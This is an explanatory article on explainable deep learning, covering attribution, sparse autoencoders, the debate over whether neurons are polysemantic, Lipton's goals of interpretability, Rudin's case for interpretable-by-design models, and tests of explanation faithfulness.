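# Explainable deep learning and the properties of neural networks it tries to improve

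## What explanations of neural networks look like and what they are meant to improve

Explainable deep learning is a research field that tries to make the behaviour of deep neural networks understandable to people. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers of simple arithmetic. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Such networks help doctors diagnose disease and banks evaluate loans and, as language models, write text and computer code. They often do this well, but the people who build them usually cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Researchers in the field try to provide explanations, a term they use loosely. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey for newcomers, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) count as an explanation any information that helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model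 behaves as it does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the wish to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in trained networks can encode recognisable features of a concept. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Publications on explainable AI only took off around 2017, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019). Many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues regard as misuse.

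### From input to output

A network works on numbers, so a photograph becomes a list of pixel brightnesses, and a sentence becomes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own numbers. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how these numbers pass through the layers of a language model until the last layer produces one new token. The process repeats for every token of the reply.

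Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear step. One common step replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive result alone:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label. During training, a program compares the output with the correct answer on many examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers therefore determine, as Barez and colleagues put it, "how models learn, but not what they learn".

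All of this arithmetic is open to inspection. The AI company Anthropic makes the point in Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*: researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly and still do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a boiler has two thermometers, with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a small network computes

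$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

and sounds an alarm when $y$ exceeds 1. The first reading has a weight of +1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. Does a higher first reading push the output up or down? At readings of 73 and 70 it pushes the output up; at 70 and 73 it pushes it down. Neither weight settles the matter, because the non-linear step switches one of the neurons off, and which one depends on the input. With a little thought a person can see that the network measures how far the thermometers disagree. But that is a fact about the whole formula, and it appears in no single weight.

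Real networks have thousands of inputs and many layers. Ras and colleagues explain that each neuron compresses many features into one number and the next layer combines those numbers again, so by the end it is very hard to trace what any one feature contributed.

One way to explain a neuron is to look at which inputs activate it, rather than at its weights. For years this worked poorly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that most neurons do have one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron that fires for foxes' faces, car fronts, cats' faces and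 pool tables, which Cammarata now interprets as a detector of pointed things. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, he found a single main meaning for about 70%; in 2023 he had done so for only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns against treating the two figures as directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a neuron with a clear label could still do something unexpected in combination with others.

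### The kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels called a saliency map. If a network labels a photograph "bedroom", the map might highlight the bed. One method computes the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Another changes part of the image and records how the output shifts. When the boiler's thermometers read 73 and 70, the gradient is +1 for the first and −1 for the second; when they read 70 and 73, the signs swap. Lipton (2016) warns of this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noting that a saliency map describes only one input and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

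Researchers can also train a simpler model to imitate the network, in the hope that people can understand the simpler model. Murdoch and Szlam did this in 2017 for a network that judges the sentiment of a text. They scored the importance of the words, picked out the most important phrases and used them to build a rule-based classifier that approximates the network's output. A simpler model can also imitate the network only near one input. LIME, a method from 2016, varies the input slightly, records the network's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. For readings near 73 and 70, that model would be $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is exactly right there but wrong when the second thermometer reads higher than the first.

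Attribution and imitation are post-hoc methods, applied after training to networks that were not designed to be explained. Other researchers build the explanation into the network. ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, compares patches of a photograph with prototype patches it learned in training, then labels the photograph using a weighted sum of the similarity scores. The explanation is the set of matching patches. The comparison is part of the network's calculation, but a person looking at two patches may see a different similarity from the one the network computed. Ras and colleagues consider such designs the hardest to apply because they require specialised knowledge, more computing power and a more difficult training process.

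A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If the first thermometer had read 71, there would have been no alarm. For a refused loan, the change might be a smaller debt. There are usually many such changes, and some, such as being ten years older, are useless to the applicant. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) therefore includes methods that offer several different counterfactuals, keep to realistic changes, or account for cause and effect between the features.

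With language models, much recent work looks for meaningful units in the network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity, a long list of numbers $x$, as a sum of a few active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. Training penalises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ as well as the total activity of the features, which leaves most features at zero for any given input. People or other AI models then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden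 Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% may be unexplained. Templeton and colleagues also admit that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes. The features' labels can be misleading too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a feature labeled "God" that might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, concludes that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its role in the mechanism is wrong. The second network may not be necessary either, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron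 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons give an equally sparse description.

Finally, a language model can explain its own answer in words, which is called a self-explanation. For example, a model asked whether a film review is positive, and why, might quote "a joy from start to finish". Some systems produce the answer first and then an explanation based on it, while others generate the two together, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. A self-explanation can also be a counterfactual, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), where models edit the input to flip their own prediction. Self-explanations are the easiest kind to read, but fluent reasons may not match the calculation behind the answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations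 of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which they often did not match. They still carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations from a different model did.

### What people want from an explanation

People almost always want a saliency map for a further purpose, such as justifying their reliance on the network, catching its mistakes, or telling a loan applicant why the bank refused them. A target property is whatever explainability research tries to improve for purposes like these.

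The first version of the field guide by Ras and colleagues, which appeared in 2020 with Ning Xie as first author, had its own word for this, "trait". It defined a trait as a property of a deep network that a user needs in order to evaluate the network's output, and it described four:

- Confidence grows when the apparent reasons for an output match the user's own thinking, for instance when a saliency map covers the part of the picture that the user would have looked at.
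- Trust means that the user no longer has to check each decision. It comes from testing and from experience.
- Safety covers consistent and reliable operation, in exceptional conditions too, and protection against choices that harm the user or society.
- Ethics requires that neither the decisions nor the way the network reaches them violate a moral code, which the user defines.

The guide is inconsistent about what a trait belongs to. It defines a trait as a property of the network, but the section's heading refers to the traits of an explanation, and the guide describes confidence as a state of the user's mind. Its test for explainability is also circular, because it relies on traits "related to explainability". The 2021 version replaces the section on traits with one on how to evaluate explanations. There, the traits are fidelity, consistency, stability and comprehensibility, and they belong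 to the explanation.

Lipton asked in 2016 why people want interpretability when machine learning already has a standard way to judge a model, by comparing its predictions with the right answers on examples held back from training. He argues that the demand arises because this test score doesn't fully reflect the consequences of errors in real use. For example, an employer who uses an algorithm for hiring wants productive staff, but also wants decisions to be ethical and legal, and ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to maximise.

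Lipton finds five aims in the literature. The first is trust, which can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model performs well, a good test score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. It can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people err too, handing over control makes results no worse. The second aim is causality, the hope that associations in a model will suggest causes for scientists to test, as with smoking and lung cancer. The third is transferability, the ability to cope with conditions unlike those in training. Lipton's example is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. This pattern was in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needs care first,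 asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that kept them alive. The fourth aim is informativeness, which means helping a human make decisions, for example by showing a doctor similar past cases alongside a diagnosis. The fifth is fair and ethical decision-making, for example in predicting who will commit another crime, where high accuracy gives little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate by race.

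Lipton infers from the demand for explanations that models are judged by a poor measure of success. If he is right, a better measure would also be a remedy, and he recommends work on that too. The case for explanations is strongest where nobody knows how to write down the objective that the measure leaves out.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later kept Lipton's five goals and added confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They also sorted the papers they reviewed by goal. More than a hundred appear under informativeness and only nine under trustworthiness, which is odd because several authors treat trustworthiness as the primary goal.

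### What each property belongs to

These lists are hard to compare because the same word can refer to different things. Xie and colleagues use "confidence" for something a user feels, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it for a generalisation of robustness and stability, which makes it a feature of the model. A gain in confidence could therefore be measured with user questionnaires in one experiment and by adding noise to the inputs in another. It helps to identify what each property belongs to, such as the user or the model.

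| Belongs to | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Transparency | A person can follow how the network itself works: as a whole, part by part, or in how it learns |
| The explanation | Faithfulness | The explanation accurately reflects what the network did to reach its output |
| The person using it | Confidence and trust | The network's apparent reasons match the person's own; the person will depend on it without checking each output |
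| The effects of its use | Safety and fairness | The network's use does not cause harm or treat people unjustly |

An explanation can improve one property without improving the others. For example, a saliency method might outline whatever object is in the picture, regardless of what the network computed. A radiologist who sees a neat outline around a tumour may become more confident, although the network is no more transparent than before and the patient may be worse off. The map is also unfaithful, which a test against the network's actual behaviour should reveal. Lipton warns that developers may tune explanations, deliberately or not, until they are plausible but misleading. Conversely, a faithful explanation can destroy a user's trust by exposing a fault, which a safety engineer would consider a success.

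Lipton's remaining aims fit the table less neatly. Informativeness depends on both the explanation and its reader, since an explanation that tells a patient something new may be useless to a surgeon. Transferability is a property of the network, but it is closely related to safety because a network that transfers poorly can cause harm when conditions change. Causality has no row because it concerns the world that the data came from. For example, a perfectly faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but learning why required knowing how the hospitals treated patients with asthma.

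## Transparency of the network itself

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency: simulatability for the whole model, decomposability for its parts, and algorithmic transparency for the procedure that trained it. Deep networks do worst on simulatability. Recent research and debate mostly concern decomposability.

### Following the whole model

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The boiler alarm from the previous section is simulatable because it needs only two subtractions and an addition. A language model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion multiplications for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 250 years to produce one token.

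Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that estimates can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

On this definition, the size of a model matters more than its type, which goes against the common view that decision trees are transparent and neural networks are not. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an endpoint that holds the answer. A tree that asks 20 questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints ($2^{20}$). Following one patient through it takes only 20 steps, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree can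 be less transparent than a compact neural network. In the boiler alarm example, the network needs only two neurons to represent "the readings differ by more than 1", while a tree whose questions each compare one thermometer with a fixed temperature needs many questions to approximate the same rule.

Researchers can measure simulatability by asking people to predict a model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. Some participants had a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage), and others had one with eight. Some could see the coefficients, while others saw only the model's prediction.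 The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions agreed on every test apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. For each of 12 test apartments, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, the best of the four groups at guessing the model's predictions was the one that saw the two-feature model with its coefficients. The group that saw all eight coefficients was the worst.

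Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. But those with the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but that difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

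The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Why would seeing the workings make people worse at noticing a fault? The later experiments point to information overload. In the third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then computed the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the model:

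$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The simple visible model and the eight-feature black box again had about the same influence. But people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note identifying the unusual apartments, which essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients.

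These experiments tested laypeople on linear models, so they do not measure how well anyone can simulate a deep network. If anything, they tested an easy case, and participants still could not make good use of a model with eight coefficients and one addition.

### Understanding the parts

Even if nobody can follow a model's whole calculation, it may still be possible to understand each part. Decomposability requires that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a coefficient in a linear model might represent the strength of an association. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs do not meet this requirement, however simple their arithmetic is.

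Lipton warns that intuitive meanings can be fragile even in linear models, where the meaning of a coefficient depends on the other inputs. For example, suppose frail people are both more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to catch flu. A model of flu risk that leaves out old age, infancy and weak immunity can then give vaccination a positive coefficient, and adding those inputs can turn it negative.

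#### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Neurons are the natural parts of a deep network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the evidence that real networks differ from this ideal to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020 Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Researchers call neurons with several such patterns polysemantic.

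The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. The two activations can be treated as coordinates on a plane, where each concept is an arrow of length 1 and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. To check whether a concept is present, the next layer can multiply the activations by the coordinates of that concept's arrow and add the results. If only "dog" is active, the check for "dog" gives 1, the checks for its two neighbours give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept.

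The code fails when two concepts that are not neighbours occur together. Each of the two then scores only 0.19, while the concept between them scores 0.62, so the network detects something that isn't there. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together. Anthropic's researchers made superposition necessary by training a network with 30 neurons to represent 400 features. Each neuron in such a network contributes to many concepts, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time.

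#### Sparse autoencoders and how to test them

If superposition is the problem, a sparse autoencoder should help, because it tries to recover the separate concepts from the mixed activity. As the previous section described, it rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum $\hat{x}$ of a few active features, each with its own direction $d_i$. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the activity of each feature is itself the output of a simple neuron:

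$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The weights $e_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine when the feature switches on. Training adjusts them, together with the directions, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction enormous, without becoming any sparser.

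This objective doesn't take into account what a feature means or whether the network uses it, so researchers have to check a proposed feature by intervening on it. They set its activity to zero or some other value, run the remaining layers as usual and see whether the output changes as they would expect from its label. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences the model's talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal levels of activity.

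Switching off part of a network can also affect concepts other than the intended one. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) links a concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Changing the neuron only within that range manipulated the concept effectively and harmed other concepts much less than masking the whole neuron did. A researcher who masks a whole neuron and sees the output change may therefore credit the wrong concept.

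Sparse autoencoders did poorly in several comparisons from 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared them on 113 datasets with simpler methods such as linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activity using labelled examples. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods did not consistently improve results, even where labels were scarce or noisy. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical work such as lie detection.

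In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to untrained language models with random weights. An automated scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network passes on information about which word it received, so a feature can respond reliably to one word without any learned computation behind it. A high interpretability score alone is therefore no evidence that the autoencoder has found parts of a learned mechanism.

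Other evidence favours autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly the same unit responds to different concepts, and found that autoencoder features separate concepts better than the original neurons do, though more sparsity did not always improve the separation. The autoencoders do seem to untangle something, but whether the network needed untangling became the main dispute in autumn 2026.

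#### Were the neurons clean all along?

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. When he gave the network less capacity, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, they should have mixed more unrelated concepts.

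Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated features have branched out from a single feature. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". thezvi quotes another of his examples, a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed more "pr" words.

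Cammarata estimates that in a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Neurons in such models can output positive or negative numbers, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. A neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each, although a person who wants to understand the neuron has to learn both. Cammarata calls the 90% figure a broad pointer. It depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

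Critics have concentrated on that last choice. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Almost any set of examples has something in common if one looks long enough, so a unifying description found after seeing the examples is weak evidence. The opposite mistake is also possible. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron may fire for both a lender and a riverside just because the text contains the word "bank" each time. Standard measures count this as two concepts squeezed into one neuron, so they overstate superposition.

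A description is more credible if it predicts something new. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested descriptions that AI agents wrote of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using only a description, another AI model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom close to the topic. In a harder test, called simulation, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also used descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

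These results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activation range, where the descriptions are also most precise. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by studying neurons' outputs instead of what activates them. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input. Only the list's scale and sign change, so a neuron that fires in many situations may still contribute the same thing each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching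 neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Whether a neuron appears to have one role or several can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated subjects, but its output has one simple effect. Describing the neuron by its output is more useful for explaining why the model wrote "John". The neuron would still be a poor detector of hacking tools, because it also responds to text about the Gospel's author.

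*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that steering a model's behaviour with selected neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model made verbs agree with their subjects.

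#### From readable neurons to a readable network

Even if nearly every neuron were readable, the work of understanding one token of output would depend on how many neurons a person had to read. Tigges and colleagues found that, for each token, they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they examined and increase the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that they left one always-active group untouched. If one includes that group and ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same error.

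inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In each family of ordinary models, where every token passes through all the neurons, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But they needed more neurons in absolute terms:

| Model family | Size (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
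| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts cover everything a model needs to predict ordinary text about as well as before, and a narrow task such as verb agreement can depend on far fewer neurons. Still, participants in the apartment experiments struggled with eight coefficients. Perfect labels for every neuron would not make a network with 286,000 relevant neurons per token more simulatable, and they would not explain what the neurons do in combination. Decomposability has improved, probably faster than most researchers expected two years ago, but large networks are still not transparent as wholes.

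According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into understandable components, but now puts less weight on that goal. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work that may help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

### What mathematicians can prove about training

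Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produces the weights. For a linear model, the training error forms a bowl-shaped surface over the possible weights. If no input is an exact combination of the others, the bowl has a single lowest point, and for squared error there is even a formula for it:

$$w^* = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ is the table of inputs and $y$ is the list of correct answers. Training the model on the same data always gives the same weights, and the proof also holds for datasets not yet collected. Lipton considers this useful when a program must retrain a model automatically on new data.

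Deep networks have no such guarantee, as the boiler alarm shows. Its first neuron has weights of +1 and −1, and its second has −1 and +1. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights but not the outputs, so there are at least two equally good solutions. Halfway between them, all four weights are zero and the alarm never sounds, whereas on a bowl-shaped surface the point halfway between two lowest points would also be a lowest point. The error surface therefore has a ridge between two valleys, and training that moves downhill may end up in either.

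A large network can learn different functions that fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. This is a problem, unlike swapped neurons, which leave the function unchanged. Theorists have made some progress since Lipton's article. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved that training reaches zero error on the training data if the network is wide enough. But the required width grows steeply with the number of examples, and zero training error does not determine how the network will behave on new data.

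Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because they are trained networks too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the same part of a Llama model and differing only in their random starting weights, shared just 30% of their features. A list of a network's "parts" found this way therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights. The network's own neurons are the same for everyone who examines them, which is a further argument for studying them directly.

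Lipton adds that human beings have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can simulate a doctor's brain, label its parts or prove what effect medical training will have on it. People still accept doctors' judgements because of their record and the reasons they give. Anyone who demands transparency from a network therefore needs to justify the stricter standard, for example by arguing that one network may make millions of decisions with the same hidden fault.

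### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should stop trying to explain opaque networks for important decisions. Her article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the network perfectly, it would be equivalent to the network, and nobody would need the network. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person whose loan or parole is at stake cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

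Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features such as age or income. She compares them with COMPAS, a secret commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues produced a list of three rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. A defendant can check these rules by hand and object to them.

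Her theoretical argument is that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and if the set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. The lack of a unique solution also complicates the theory of training, but here it helps because designers can choose among the models. The argument is weaker for photographs or text, where a single pixel or letter means nothing on its own and any accurate model must first build its own concepts.

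Calling a model interpretable is a claim about people, so it has to be tested on people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that user behaviour, rather than the designer's intuition, should define what is interpretable. In their experiments, people could easily predict the output of a linear model with two visible coefficients, the sort of model Rudin recommends, but this did not help them catch its mistakes. The same doubt applies to prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, from Rudin's group, which justify a label by pointing to similar image patches. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found in *HIVE* that people judge similarity differently from the network, and that such explanations did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

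The apartment experiments don't refute Rudin. The participants had practised on at most ten apartments before the test. An analyst with an afternoon to study the model could see that it adds $350,000 per bathroom, work out which apartments it would overprice and add a rule for them. With a black box, the analyst could find the error only by chance. Seeing how a model works may help people who audit it much more than people who use it case by case, and experiments on one group are weak evidence about the other.

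How much accuracy an interpretable design loses depends on the data. The loss appears small for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, which sum a separate curve for each feature, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. The loss is modest for images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points in recognising bird species.

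For language, the trade-off is much worse so far. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This made the models' mechanisms simpler and easier to read, but for a given model size, the extra sparsity reduced capability. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in the models people use every day. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is a more hopeful precedent, because engineers had introduced the changes that made its neurons readable in order to make networks learn better.

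## Faithfulness of explanations that mark important inputs

People cannot follow everything a large network does, so they often use explanations that mark certain inputs as important, such as words in a review or pixels in a scan. These explanations help an auditor only if the marked inputs are the ones the network used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many authors conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the network reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. When a judge sees an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind, because the judge will take it for the real basis of the prediction.

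If faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties, some popular tests of faithfulness measure plausibility instead. One test asks people whether a heatmap looks right, but people who need the heatmap don't already know how the network works, so they can only judge whether it is plausible. Another test compares the heatmap with regions that experts marked. This also measures plausibility, because the network may have used something the experts would never look at, which an auditor would want to find out.

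Even an explanation that helps people make better decisions can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted content words more and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. They also argue that when a model is designed to be interpretable, as Rudin recommends, its explanations still have to be tested for faithfulness.

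### Three assumptions behind the tests

There is no standard way to compare an explanation with a network's "reasoning", meaning the calculation that leads from the input to the output, so researchers have invented many tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rely on three assumptions that researchers rarely state.

| Assumption | What it says | Test that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Find two models that make the same predictions and check that their explanations match |
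| Prediction assumption | A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Change the input slightly, without changing the output, and check that the explanation stays similar |
| Linearity assumption | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently | Delete the parts marked as important and check that the output changes |

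The model assumption also justifies a simpler test for explanations that are themselves models, such as a list of rules. Researchers measure how often the rules give the same output as the network, which is called fidelity. If the explanation cannot produce outputs itself, they can ask people to predict the network's output from the input and the explanation alone.

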